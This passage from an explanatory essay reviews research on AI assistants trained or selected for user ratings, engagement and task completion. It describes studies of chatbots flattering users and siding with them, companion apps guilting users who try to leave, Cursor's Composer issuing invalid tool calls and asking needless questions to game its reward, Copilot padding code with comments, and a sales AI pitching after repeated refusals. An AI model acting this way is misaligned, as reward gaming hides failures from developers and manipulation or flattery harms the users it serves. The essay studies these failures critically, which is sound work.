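These rates are approximate. The researchers report that over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but this is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. Random guesses would meet it 62.5% of the time if all the levels were equally common. It also counts as agreement a conversation that a person rated mild and the model rated moderate, even though the researchers included only cases rated moderate or above in their main results on approval.

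The above-average approval for moderate and severe cases comes from a separate sample of over 500,000 user-rated interactions, and it held on each of the three scales. When users' own words suggested that harm had already happened, approval was still above average if they had adopted a false belief, but well below average if they had acted on the assistant's advice against their own values. In the December conversations, for example, some users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, then regretted it and said things like "it wasn't me".

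Differences between topics don't seem to explain the high ratings, because the researchers found similar patterns in every domain. But they had no ratings of alternative replies to the same users. Someone who asks "am I wrong?" wants a verdict and may be pleased to get one, but might have been just as pleased with a reply that helped them work out the answer. Each rating also covered a whole conversation, so it doesn't show which reply the user liked.

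The researchers examined a preference model, a type of reward model, but not what happens when a company trains an assistant on these ratings, so the study can't pass the four-part test. With Claude's help, they wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to lead an assistant to take over the user's judgement. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each prompt, and the preference model chose among them. The share of harmful choices changed little when the model had more replies to choose from.

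This is some evidence that rewarding human preferences doesn't have to make the problem worse. Anthropic had trained this preference model to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, rather than training it on thumbs-up ratings alone. Still, the model that graded the replies was inconsistent, and choosing the best of 32 replies usually puts less pressure on an assistant's behaviour than full training does.

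It is also unclear whether the assistant replaced users' own judgement or whether users had already chosen not to judge for themselves. In most of the worrying conversations about values and decisions, users asked for a verdict, a plan or a script, and they seldom pushed back. Sharma and colleagues accept that the high ratings could reflect a lasting human wish to defer to others.

### Advice that takes the user's side

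In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) used three experiments with 2,405 participants to test how agreeable advice affects people. In the most realistic experiment, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned each person a chatbot instructed to treat their actions as either justified or unjustified.

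Participants then answered questions on seven-point scales. The table shows how the average answers of the group that got the approving chatbot differed from the other group's. The last two rows come from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), a preprint of the same paper.

| Answer | Difference in points | Relative difference |
|---|---|---|
| How far they had been in the right | +1.0 | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −0.5 | −10% |
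| Quality of the chatbot's replies | +0.5 | +9% |
| Likelihood of using it again for similar questions | +0.6 | +13% |

In the other two experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a single reply. The effects on their judgement and willingness to make amends were larger. Neither a warm, human tone nor being told that the reply came from a person significantly changed these effects.

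The main weakness of the live experiment is that the comparison chatbot was disapproving, not neutral. Nobody discussed their conflict with an even-handed chatbot, or thought about it for the same length of time without one. The researchers had chosen ambiguous kinds of conflict, so some participants may have had good reason to resent the criticism. Disapproval may have made people more apologetic and less keen to use the chatbot again, which could explain part of each difference between the groups. The experiment shows that the side an assistant takes affects people's intentions, but it doesn't show how much flattery changes them compared with no advice. Participants also stated their intentions straight after the chat, and the researchers didn't check whether anyone later apologised.

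The clearest sign of displacement is in the chatbots' replies. In an exploratory analysis, the approving chatbot mentioned the other person in the conflict, and that person's point of view, less often than the disapproving one did, so its users would have had fewer prompts to consider the other side. Participants didn't seem to notice that the advice was one-sided, since they described both chatbots as objective or fair about equally often. If users can't tell when an assistant leaves something out, their ratings won't penalise the omission.

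Deployed models also tend to take the user's side. Cheng and colleagues found that 11 models, including GPT-4o, affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. On 2,000 Reddit posts where other readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average. A model that answered at random would have done so half the time, so this second result alone can't distinguish flattery from poor judgement.

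In these experiments, the researchers set each chatbot's attitude with instructions. No company trained or chose an assistant for approval, so the results don't meet the first part of the test. But if a company had run the live experiment as an A/B test and picked the chatbot with the higher ratings, it would have released the one that left people less willing to make amends.

### Mistakes that users notice

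A company that ignored approval would lose useful information. OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and Han and colleagues found that people sometimes gave hearts to factual answers they thought were correct. Users can often tell when code doesn't run or a reply has misunderstood them. In the Claude data, ratings were also low when people had acted on advice and regretted it. Approval is least reliable when users like the fault or don't know about it.

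Users helped expose the GPT-4o problem too, but through public complaints after the A/B tests had gone well. This may be because flattery is easier to recognise after many replies than after one. Fortune's reporter enjoyed hearing that some ideas were "amazing" and "a game-changer", then began to wonder whether ChatGPT would ever say that an idea was second-rate. It may also be that the people who complained were unusual. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe them as OpenAI's most vocal users, and an average across all users can hide a minority's objections.

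Reducing flattery can lower user approval. According to the same report, OpenAI's next default model, GPT-5, was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking, but some users complained that it was colder and said they felt they had lost a friend.

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would weigh long-term satisfaction much more heavily and let qualitative concerns block a launch even when A/B tests looked good. Measuring satisfaction later should help with advice that people come to regret, such as a suggested message to a partner that they wish they hadn't sent. It would help less with false beliefs. Most of the Claude users who had acted on a false belief still held it at the end of the conversation, and someone who still believes a conspiracy theory a month later may be grateful to the assistant that confirmed it.

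## What happened when chatbots were optimised for engagement?

Engagement data are far more plentiful than ratings, because everyone who uses a chatbot leaves a record of how much they used it, while most people never rate its replies. Companies that make chatbots for entertainment and companionship have openly optimised for engagement, and some have published the results.

### Longer chats at Chai

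Chai runs an app in which people talk to chatbots that act as friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023) describes how the company used its logs to train reward models. One model predicted whether the conversation would continue after a given reply. The chatbot wrote four candidate replies to each message, and the app showed the user the one with the highest score.

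The researchers tested this reward model and two others for 30 days, each on a separate group of new users. The second model predicted whether the user would accept the reply without pressing a button for another one, and the third predicted whether the user would accept the reply and continue the conversation. The table shows the changes relative to a fourth group, which had no reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Average conversation length | Share of users active on day 30 |
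|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user accepts the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

If Chai had chosen among the three models by conversation length, it would have picked the one that did least to bring people back. Two engagement metrics can therefore rank the same chatbots differently, and whether a chatbot is good for users is a separate question. Fewer annoying replies can't alone explain why some models brought back more users than others, because all three reduced requests for another reply by about 8% to 9%.

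Conversation length also depends on how quickly the chatbot replies. When the researchers delayed each reply by one second, conversations became 3% shorter, and a two-second delay made them 6% shorter. A more thoughtful reply that took longer to produce would have to lengthen conversations enough to offset the effect of the delay.

Chai's experiment meets the first two parts of the four-part test, since the company optimised for engagement and engagement rose. But the researchers didn't measure users' wellbeing or any unscored activity, so the experiment can't show crowding out.

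### How Meta trained its social characters

Meta's AI characters are a larger and more recent case. People can create these characters and chat with them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Nie and colleagues describe 15 versions of the model behind them, seven of which predate the public launch in July 2024. Their stated goal was to increase engagement.

A developer can't train a model directly on a week of usage totals, because the totals don't show which replies to change. Meta's team therefore worked in repeated rounds, sampling recent conversations, removing near-duplicates and limiting any one character to 3% of the sample. Trained annotators compared possible replies and chose the more engaging one, and the team trained a reward model to predict their choices.

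Next, the team had several models write replies to real users' messages, and trained the new version to imitate the replies that scored highest. Reinforcement learning then raised the scores further. If the new version did well in offline tests, the team compared it with the current one in a seven-day A/B test. They used conversations with the version they released as data for the next round.

The main reward therefore came from annotators' opinions of what was engaging, not directly from usage data. The team also trained models to predict five signals from users' behaviour, including whether the user sent another message within ten minutes of a reply, but kept only two, continuing the conversation and giving a thumbs-up. They used these two signals to help choose examples for imitation, but judged them too easy to exploit in reinforcement learning.

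Meta's team reported that users often gave no thumbs-up to an early clarifying question but did give one to the concrete answer that followed. The model that predicted thumbs-ups therefore favoured long replies over clarifying questions. Zhang, Knox and Choi had suspected that ratings had this effect, although Meta's team give no figures for it. The team also found that thumbs-ups clustered at the end of conversations, as hearts did on Meta AI.

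The ten-minute signal has a different bias, towards replies that get an immediate response. It counts a user as having stopped if they spend fifteen minutes considering a good question, but as having continued if they write "What do you mean?"

The team had to keep repeating the loop because their reward models went out of date quickly. The models correctly predicted only 50% to 55% of annotators' choices in live chats collected after their training data, compared with 50% for guessing. Training on the new chats raised their accuracy to between 63% and 67%.

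### Breadth and depth

Meta's A/B tests measured the breadth and depth of engagement. Breadth is the average share of days on which a user was active, and depth is the average amount of use among people who used the characters at all:

$$\text{breadth} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{d_i}{7} \qquad\qquad \text{depth} = \frac{\sum_i S_i}{m}$$

Here $n$ is the number of users in the group, $d_i$ is the number of days in the week user $i$ was active, $S_i$ is that user's total use, such as messages sent, and $m$ is the number of users who were active at least once.

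Depth can rise even if people use the product less. Suppose that out of 100 people, 40 send 20 messages each, 10 send 5 each, and the rest send none. Depth is 850 ÷ 50 = 17 messages per active user. If a new version drives away the 10 light users and changes nothing else, depth rises to 800 ÷ 40 = 20. Breadth would fall, though, so a company that looked at both metrics would notice.

The table shows how each version released after the launch changed these metrics. An asterisk means the 95% confidence interval includes zero. The last column shows how often the reward model scored the new version's reply above the old version's when both answered the same user messages.

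| Version | Breadth | Depth | Reward-model win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4%* | +3.5%* | 52.2% |
| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4%* | 53.6% |
| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% |
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% |
| 12 | +0.05%* | −2.9% | 70.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% |
| 15 | +0.4%* | +5.0% | 55.7% |

Nie and colleagues summarise this as gains in both breadth and depth for seven of the eight versions. In their detailed figures, each metric rose for seven versions, but not the same seven, so only six gained on both. Five of the gains on each metric were statistically significant. Still, engagement clearly increased over the series.

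Some of the increase probably came from changes that users wanted. Version 9 introduced pictures on request, and its breadth was 1.7% higher than that of a text-only version. Refusals of harmless requests also fell, from 48.8% of replies for version 9 to 14.9% for version 14, on test messages drawn from real traffic. Someone who comes back because a character no longer refuses to talk about ordinary things may well be better off.

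### Why version 12 failed

The reward model scored Version 12's replies to users' messages above the previous version's 70.7% of the time. But in the A/B test, depth fell by 2.9% and breadth hardly changed. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed the model towards replies for which the reward model's scores were unreliable. They decided to keep future win rates below 65%, and ideally near 60%.

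The evidence for that ceiling is weak, because versions 11 and 14 also exceeded it and still produced large gains. The researchers had a second warning sign that separates version 12 from the others more clearly. On conversations from Meta's internal testing, version 12's win rate was only 43.7%, so the reward model usually scored the old version higher. Versions 11 and 14 had win rates well above 50% on both kinds of conversation.

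In Version 12, the reward model failed as a proxy for engagement. The case doesn't show that engagement was itself a poor proxy for benefit to users. Meta could detect the problem because its A/B test measured engagement. If a version had raised engagement but left users worse off, it would have passed the same test.

### Maths and coding scores

Nie and colleagues also compared version 7 with Llama 3 70B, the general-purpose model they list as its baseline. The character model scored 50.5% on MATH, a set of competition problems, against 68.0% for the baseline. On MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, it scored 66.6% against 86.0%. The other differences were smaller. For example, it scored 92.3% against 95.1% on GSM8K, a set of easier maths problems.

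Training for engagement could have caused these gaps, but the comparison can't isolate its effect. Meta's team also trained the model to stay in character, follow safety rules and make pictures, and mixed in only some of the data used to train the general-purpose model. They didn't train a second version the same way but without the engagement reward. Version 7 also came before the public launch, so it hadn't been trained on the large volume of public conversations that shaped later versions.

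The trend across versions is also inconclusive. MATH scores rose with more rounds of engagement training, from 35.4% for version 2 to 50.5% for version 7 and 58.7% for version 14. Between versions 8 and 14, the score on MBPP, a coding test, fell from 70.0% to 55.8%, but the score on HumanEval, another coding test, was 76.2% for both versions.

None of these tests would detect a loss of curiosity or candour. Such a loss would matter more to most users than weaker coding, since few people ask a fictional character to write Python.

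### Behaviour that the engagement tests missed

Meta tracked some aspects of the characters' style. The share of replies with positive sentiment rose from 47.3% for version 1 to 63.0% for version 8, and the share free of preaching rose from 76.3% for version 4 to 94.9% for version 11. Most users would welcome fewer lectures, but a character that stops lecturing may also stop raising reasonable objections to a user's plan. The listed metrics don't distinguish between these two changes, and they don't count clarifying questions or expressions of doubt.

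A behaviour can change in training even when it is hidden from the reward model. Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from replies before the reward model scored them, so using emojis could not directly earn a higher score. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of training. The researchers think that the chatbot was copying and amplifying the style of earlier messages in the conversations. Other unscored behaviours could just as well decrease, and a developer would have to measure them to find out.

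The evidence on Meta's characters therefore meets no more of the four-part test than the evidence on Chai's chatbots did. Meta optimised for engagement and got more of it, but the researchers had no independent measure showing that a valuable activity had declined. Engagement is also a better measure of what users want here than it would be for a career-advice assistant, since many people talk to fictional characters for fun and may chat longer because they are enjoying the story.

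### Predicting returns to an assistant

Meta has since applied the same kind of metric to a general assistant. Li and colleagues trained an engagement classifier to predict whether users return within six hours, then checked its predictions against 489 comparisons between versions, from 27 A/B tests. The raw score got the direction wrong in 31 of the last 113 comparisons, which they used to confirm their earlier findings.

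All 31 errors came from comparisons between models of different capability. The raw score correctly predicted the direction of only one of the 35 such comparisons. In an earlier batch of tests, it predicted higher engagement in all 22 comparisons of this kind, but engagement fell in every one. The classifier had learned which replies in past conversations tended to precede a user's return, and that pattern evidently didn't carry over to models of a different capability.

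The corrected score was a weighted sum that included three other quantities, with weights the researchers had fixed before the tests began. In the earlier batch, adding just one of these quantities, the new model's relative capability, was enough to reverse the wrong predictions. The correction therefore worked mainly by adding information about the models, and did not make the classifier more accurate at scoring replies.

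When the two models had equal capability, the correction made little difference. A/B tests found real changes in engagement in 33 of 78 such comparisons. The raw score identified 23 of these changes and the corrected score 25, and neither score got the direction of a change wrong. Most of Meta's practical uses for the score involve models of equal capability.

The team used the raw score only to decide which candidates to test on users, and they recommend that people review its results before rejecting a candidate. If they had used it as a training reward, they might have repeated the failure of version 12. The score still has some influence over which assistant users get, because rejected candidates never reach an A/B test.

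Li and colleagues acknowledge that "engagement is not user welfare". A user whose dinner went well may come back within six hours to plan dessert, and a user whose dinner went badly may come back to ask what went wrong, but both get the same label. They warn that optimising for returns could reward needlessly long interactions. They also note that screening could discard a version that greatly helps a small group of users. People who use an assistant for reflection could be such a group.

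The study shows that Meta can use predicted engagement to select versions of an assistant. It doesn't measure how those choices affected what users did, so it can't meet the third part of the test.

### When users say goodbye

When a user tries to leave, a chatbot has an opportunity to prolong the session. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied how companion apps use this opportunity. They had GPT-4o play a user who exchanged four messages with a companion and then said goodbye. They repeated this 200 times on each of six apps, and two of the researchers read the companions' last replies.

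On five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of the replies to a user's goodbye put emotional pressure on the user to stay. Some made the user feel guilty or hinted at something worth staying for, and others ignored the goodbye or described physically holding the user back. The rate was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. The sixth app, a wellbeing app called Flourish that belongs to a public benefit corporation, produced no such replies.

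These results show how common the tactics were in short simulated chats, but not why the companions used them. The researchers didn't know how the companies had trained their models. On three of the apps, they talked to randomly chosen popular characters, and some of the characters' creators may have wanted them to be clingy. Chai used the tactics at the lowest rate of the five, even though its researchers had described rewarding replies that kept conversations going.

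De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether the tactics work. They had 1,161 adults talk to a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then send a goodbye message. Each person received one of six replies, assigned at random, and could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| Wishes the user a peaceful day | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
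| Wants to say one more thing first | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Complains of not getting an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Protests that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Claims to need the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

All five manipulative replies increased engagement, but enjoyment didn't explain the increase. Curiosity helped explain why people stayed when Jessie had one more thing to say, and anger helped explain why manipulative replies made people send more messages. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people answered a manipulative reply. In about three-quarters of them, users repeated that they were leaving, many of them politely.

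An engagement metric would count these messages as a success, because a user who writes "You can't stop me" within ten minutes has continued the conversation, just like a user who is enjoying it. Meta's assistant learned to say goodbye too often when it was trained on heart reactions, but an assistant trained to get more messages could learn to make leaving harder.

The experiment may exaggerate or understate the effect in ordinary use because participants had to stay for the first 15 minutes, left when the researchers told them to, and had no history with Jessie. Even for the most effective reply, the extra time averaged just over a minute and a half. In a final experiment, manipulative replies made people more likely to say they would stop using the app and criticise it to others. A company could therefore gain longer sessions but lose returning users. Chai's results also suggest that session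 length and user retention do not always move together.

The goodbye experiment is strong evidence that certain replies increase engagement, but it isn't an example of optimisation crowding out other activities, because the researchers wrote the replies themselves and no company had trained or selected them to raise a metric. The replies must also have delayed whatever people would have done next, but the study measured that delay only as time spent in the chat, which is the engagement metric itself. An independent measure would have to follow people after they left the chat.

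### Use and loneliness

Some of the time people spend with AI companions may be good for them. De Freitas and colleagues cite their earlier research showing that these companions can relieve loneliness. A survey that found heavy users lonelier than light users wouldn't contradict this, because lonely people may seek out companions more. It wouldn't rule out harm either, since heavy use could also add to loneliness.

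A long-running A/B test of engagement training could distinguish between these explanations if the company also asked participants how lonely they felt and how much time they spent with other people. Chai and Meta already run A/B tests, but their published results on engagement don't include either outcome.

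## What happened when assistants were judged by tasks completed?

A programmer who asks for code will eventually keep it or throw it away, whereas a chat with a fictional character has no natural end. Coding tools can therefore be optimised for completed work as well as for usage. GitHub and Cursor have both described the results of optimising for completed work, and both had to change their metrics or rewards in the process.

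### Suggestions that are easy to accept

GitHub Copilot suggests code as a programmer types, and its acceptance rate is the share of suggestions that programmers accept. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that the company originally optimised Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, but then realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions.

Suppose Copilot can either finish the current line, which saves 10 characters of typing, or write a whole function, which saves 300. Programmers accept 50% of the line endings and 20% of the functions. The line endings are accepted more often, but they save an average of 5 characters per suggestion, compared with 60 for the functions. A model trained only to maximize its acceptance rate would learn to finish lines instead of writing functions.

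A company can also raise the acceptance rate without improving its suggestions. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) draws on 66,329 logged interactions and proposes removing the suggestions that programmers would probably reject. Suppose programmers accept 30 of every 100 suggestions, and the tool then hides the 40 least promising, including 4 they would have accepted. They now accept 26 of 60, so the acceptance rate rises from 30% to 43%. Programmers get fewer interruptions, which many would welcome, but lose four useful suggestions.

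GitHub responded by optimising for other metrics too, including the number of suggested characters that programmers accept and then keep. This gives a long suggestion more credit than a short one. But an early version of a later model, trained with reinforcement learning, wrote completions that were too long and had too many comments, the notes that explain code to human readers. GitHub calls this reward hacking, earning reward in a way the developer didn't intend. It fixed this by penalising unnecessary comments.

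That penalty probably suits experienced programmers, who can find comments a nuisance, but beginners may need comments to understand the code. None of the metrics GitHub names measures understanding.

GitHub reports that acceptance later rose by 12% and accepted-and-retained characters by 20%, so the two measures can improve together. On the four-part test, the company clearly optimised the acceptance rate, but it published no figures showing that this made longer or more ambitious suggestions rarer. Its account is a credible warning from people who used the metric, but not a measured case of crowding out.

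### Two loopholes in Composer's training

Cursor's rewards depend on what happens after the programmer accepts the code. In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues reported an A/B test in which live training improved Composer 1.5 on both of their main measures. The measure of edits that stayed in the codebase rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%. Replies also came 10.3% faster, which may have prevented some dissatisfied follow-ups.

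Composer learned to exploit two flaws in the reward. The first involved tool calls, the commands Composer issues to read files or run programs. Cursor's software originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call, so those examples could never earn a negative reward. Composer learned to issue an invalid call when it was likely to fail at a task. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

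The second flaw made Composer ask too many questions. Part of the reward came from the edits it made, and it couldn't lose points for code it didn't write. Suppose, for illustration, that an edit the user likes earns 1 point, an edit the user dislikes costs 1 point, and a question earns 0. If an edit has probability $p$ of pleasing the user, its average value is

$$p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$$

so asking a question is the better choice whenever $p$ is below one half, even if the request was perfectly clear. Cursor's real reward was more complicated, but it had the same weakness, in that nothing ever made asking a worse choice than a risky edit. The share of replies with edits would have fallen steeply if Cursor hadn't noticed the trend and changed the reward to stabilise it.

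Human raters tend to undervalue clarifying questions, while this reward overvalued them because asking was safe. Neither score depended on whether the question helped. Jackson and colleagues want Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the only result they show for the fix is the editing rate, so the fix may have removed useful questions along with the evasive ones.

They argue that reward hacking is easier to catch in live training than in a simulation, because a model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, while real users complain when they don't get what they need. If the reward truly captures what users want, raising it must make the model better, and each exploit reveals a flaw to fix.

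That argument is reasonable for faults that users notice quickly. Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, which is long enough to find out that a program crashes, but not to discover a security hole that nobody exploits until next year or that the programmer can no longer explain how the software works. Cursor expects feedback to become rarer but clearer as Composer takes on longer tasks, because users will judge a complete piece of work, but they may still not judge what they learned from it.

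Cursor's account meets the first two parts of the test, since the company trained on its metrics and they improved. But editing declined during the second exploit, and the reward was supposed to encourage editing. The company had designed the reward badly and repaired it. Cursor published no separate measure of anything the reward left out.

### Customers who give up

Customer service has no equivalent of code that stays in the codebase. Companies commonly judge a customer-service assistant by its containment rate, the share of conversations that end without a transfer to a human. They may also track its resolution rate, the share in which it solves the customer's problem.

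Containment is easy to log, but resolution is a matter of judgement, and companies define it differently. They can ask customers whether the problem is solved, though many won't answer. If a company instead assumes that a case is resolved when the customer leaves and doesn't write back within a set time, someone who gives up is counted as a success, as they always are under a containment rate.

Suppose 1,000 customers contact a company, and a new version of its assistant makes it harder to reach a human:

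| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant solves the problem | 500 | 500 |
| Human takes over and solves it | 300 | 100 |
| Customer gives up | 200 | 400 |
| Containment rate | 70% | 90% |
| Customers whose problem is solved | 80% | 60% |

Containment rises by 20 percentage points, even though the assistant is no better at solving problems and 200 more customers leave without help. The resolution rate would rise by the same amount if silence were counted as success.

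Hong and colleagues found that real users often leave quietly after a failure. A company could catch some of these failures by checking whether the customer phoned or wrote again within a month, but it would miss customers who had gone to a competitor.

High containment isn't necessarily bad. Someone who wants to know when a shop opens is better off with an instant answer than a ten-minute wait for a person. The containment rate is misleading mainly when customers have a problem the assistant can't solve.

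### Good conversations and completed sales

A company could grade the conversations themselves instead of relying on how they end. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce*, tested whether such grades predict sales. They studied a Chinese matchmaking platform where parents pay for help finding partners for their adult children.

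In the main analysis, Claude Opus 4.6 graded 60 conversations between parents and human consultants, 25 of which had led to a payment. It scored each one from 1 to 5 on seven qualities. The table shows how strongly each score correlated with payment, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| Quality | Correlation with a sale |
|---|---|
| Finding out what the parent needs | 0.37 |
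| Judging when to press ahead and when to pause | 0.35 |
| Empathy | 0.18 |
| Accuracy about the product | 0.16 |
| Dealing with objections | 0.14 |
| Keeping to the company's standards | 0.14 |
| Remembering the conversation so far | 0.02 |
| Weighted total | 0.27 |

Only the first two qualities had a statistically significant relationship with sales after the researchers corrected for testing seven at once. The total score predicted sales less well than either, apparently because it included qualities that had little to do with buying, though the researchers didn't test whether this difference could be due to chance. If the total scores were roughly normally distributed, a conversation that led to a sale would outscore one that didn't about 65% of the time. So the two proxies, total score and sales, agreed more often than not, but a company choosing between consultants could easily make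 a different choice depending on which one it used.

Asking about people's needs went with more sales, which is encouraging because many metrics give no credit for it. However, parents who had already decided to buy may have answered more questions, making the consultant look more thorough. The researchers make a similar point about pacing. They didn't test whether the pattern holds for AI consultants.

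The platform had introduced an AI consultant in 2025. In a small pilot, it seemed to hold better conversations than humans, with an average score of 2.62 against 2.47, but to sell nothing. The pilot couldn't show whether quality and sales conflicted, because the human conversations all came from completed sales, while the researchers chose the AI ones for high user engagement. In the main sample, which left out the AI, higher-quality conversations were associated with more sales.

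The AI's conversations show why counting completed steps is risky. The researchers analysed 100 conversations, of which 72 reached the stage of trying to close the sale. They examined ten conversations more closely and found that in six, the AI continued its pitch after the user had rejected it at least three times. A metric that gave credit for reaching the final stage would have rewarded this persistence.

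A completed sale does not show that the parents got what they wanted. In a set of successful human conversations, half showed signs of lost trust after the purchase, and 43% mentioned a refund. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that optimising for the first sale could conflict with users' long-term welfare.

### Working code and a failed quiz

A finished task can also have a hidden downside when the result is exactly what the user asked for. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied whether programmers learn less when an assistant helps them with unfamiliar work. Anthropic's summary of the research describes a trial with 52 mostly junior software engineers who all used Python regularly but didn't know Trio, a Python library for writing programs that handle several operations at once.

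The researchers randomly assigned participants to work with or without an AI assistant. Everyone received some starter code and a short explanation of the relevant ideas. They then had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio. The assistant could see the participant's code and write a correct solution on request. Afterward, participants took a quiz without AI. They knew about the quiz in advance, but the researchers had encouraged them to work as quickly as possible.

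Participants with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those without it. The gap was largest on questions about finding and explaining errors, perhaps because people working alone had run into more errors and had to fix them. Participants with AI finished about two minutes sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant. Some of them spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

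How people used the assistant seemed to matter more than whether they had it. The researchers watched screen recordings and sorted 24 participants into six groups:

| How participants used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
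| Repeatedly had it check or fix their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

Weighted by the number of people, the first three groups averaged 33% on the quiz and the last three averaged 69%, about the same as participants without AI. On a metric that recorded only working code and time taken, people who had the assistant write everything would rank slightly above those who also asked it how the code worked. Those who asked took less than five minutes longer and scored more than twice as high on the quiz.

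Those groups are tiny, though, and participants chose how to use the assistant. People who asked good questions may have been better programmers or more interested in Trio, so the table doesn't show that asking questions caused the higher scores. The quiz also came immediately after the task, and the researchers don't know whether the gap would last. A programmer who will never use Trio again may be happy with working code they don't understand.

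### Maths with and without the tutor

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger trial that varied both access to the assistant and its design. Nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school took part in autumn 2023. According to PsyPost, the trial covered about fifty classrooms and four 90-minute sessions, on topics that made up roughly 15% of the term's maths curriculum.

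In each session, students practised with their notes and textbook. One group also had GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. Another had GPT Tutor, which also ran on GPT-4 but had instructions that drew on teachers' advice. According to Knowledge at Wharton, it gave students hints instead of direct answers. The third group had no AI. All the students then took an exam without help.

| Compared with students without AI | GPT Base | GPT Tutor |
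|---|---|---|
| Grades on practice problems | 48% higher | 127% higher |
| Grades on the exam | 17% lower | Little or no loss |

(These are relative differences, so 17% lower means 17% of the comparison group's grade, not 17 marks out of 100.)

Students who used GPT Base did much better on practice problems but worse once they lost access to it, and the researchers found that they had used it as a crutch. A company that judged the tool by practice problems solved would have concluded that it greatly helped students with maths. GPT Tutor largely prevented this harm, but students who used it did no better on the exam than those who studied without AI, despite doing far better in practice.

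Students did get higher practice grades with GPT Tutor, the less harmful assistant, than with GPT Base. A company that compared the two only on practice grades would have chosen GPT Tutor without considering the exam. So a task-completion metric doesn't always work against learning. But students also got high practice grades with GPT Base, so a company that never tried a tutor would have had no reason to look for one.

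The classroom setting may also have made GPT Tutor look better than it would in the open market. Its students were supervised, whereas someone doing homework alone could close an assistant that offered hints and open one that offered answers. If the company counted that as an abandoned task, the tutor's completion score would fall.

Other research also distinguishes what people achieve with help from what they can do afterwards. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) contrast AI systems with a human mentor, who may put someone's growth ahead of immediate results. But AI help doesn't inevitably reduce learning. In another experiment, undergraduates scored higher on tests after studying an unfamiliar topic with ordinary AI tools, and the gains lasted at least a week.

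Unlike GitHub and Cursor, the trials by Shen and Tamkin and by Bastani and colleagues provide an independent measure of a valuable activity and a randomised comparison. However, neither trial trained or selected an assistant to complete more tasks. Both compared people who had an assistant with people who didn't, and Bastani and colleagues also compared two sets of instructions. Access to the assistant caused the lower scores, which a task-completion metric would miss. But the trials don't show that optimising such a metric made any assistant worse for learning, so they fail the first part of the test.

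### Fewer questions about finished work

Usage data suggest that people may also examine an assistant's work less critically when it looks finished. The *AI Fluency Index* (Anthropic, 2026) covers 9,830 conversations with several exchanges each, all from one week in January 2026. Claude produced an artifact, such as a document, an app or code, in 12.3% of them. Software checked each conversation for 11 kinds of user behaviour.

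| User's behaviour | Difference when Claude produced an artifact |
|---|---|
| Clarifies the goal | +14.7 percentage points |
| Specifies a format | +14.5 |
| Gives examples | +13.4 |
| Builds on earlier replies to refine the work | +9.7 |
| Points out missing context | −5.2 |
| Checks facts | −3.7 |
| Asks Claude to explain its reasoning | −3.1 |

People gave Claude more direction when they wanted an artifact but challenged its reasoning less. They also refined these outputs more often than other replies, so accepting the first version doesn't fully explain the difference. Across the whole sample, conversations with refinement were 5.6 times as likely to include a challenge to Claude's reasoning, so we might have expected more challenges in artifact conversations.

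One explanation is that a polished document makes people less suspicious. But the tasks differed too, and someone choosing the colours for a web page has fewer facts to check than someone asking about a contract. Many people also test an artifact outside the conversation. A programmer who finds a bug by running the code has checked it more thoroughly than one who asks Claude whether it is sure, but only the question appears in the chat.

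The data also come from a single week, so they can't show whether people have become less critical over time. Anthropic doesn't link the pattern to any metric it used to train Claude, and people may have trusted neatly formatted pages just as much before assistants could produce them.

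## Does it show that an assistant serves people if they come back?

Session length, thumbs-ups and finished tasks can all rise while users get less of what they need. Return visits look like a better guide, because someone who opens an assistant again a week later has had time to find out whether its advice worked and could have gone elsewhere.

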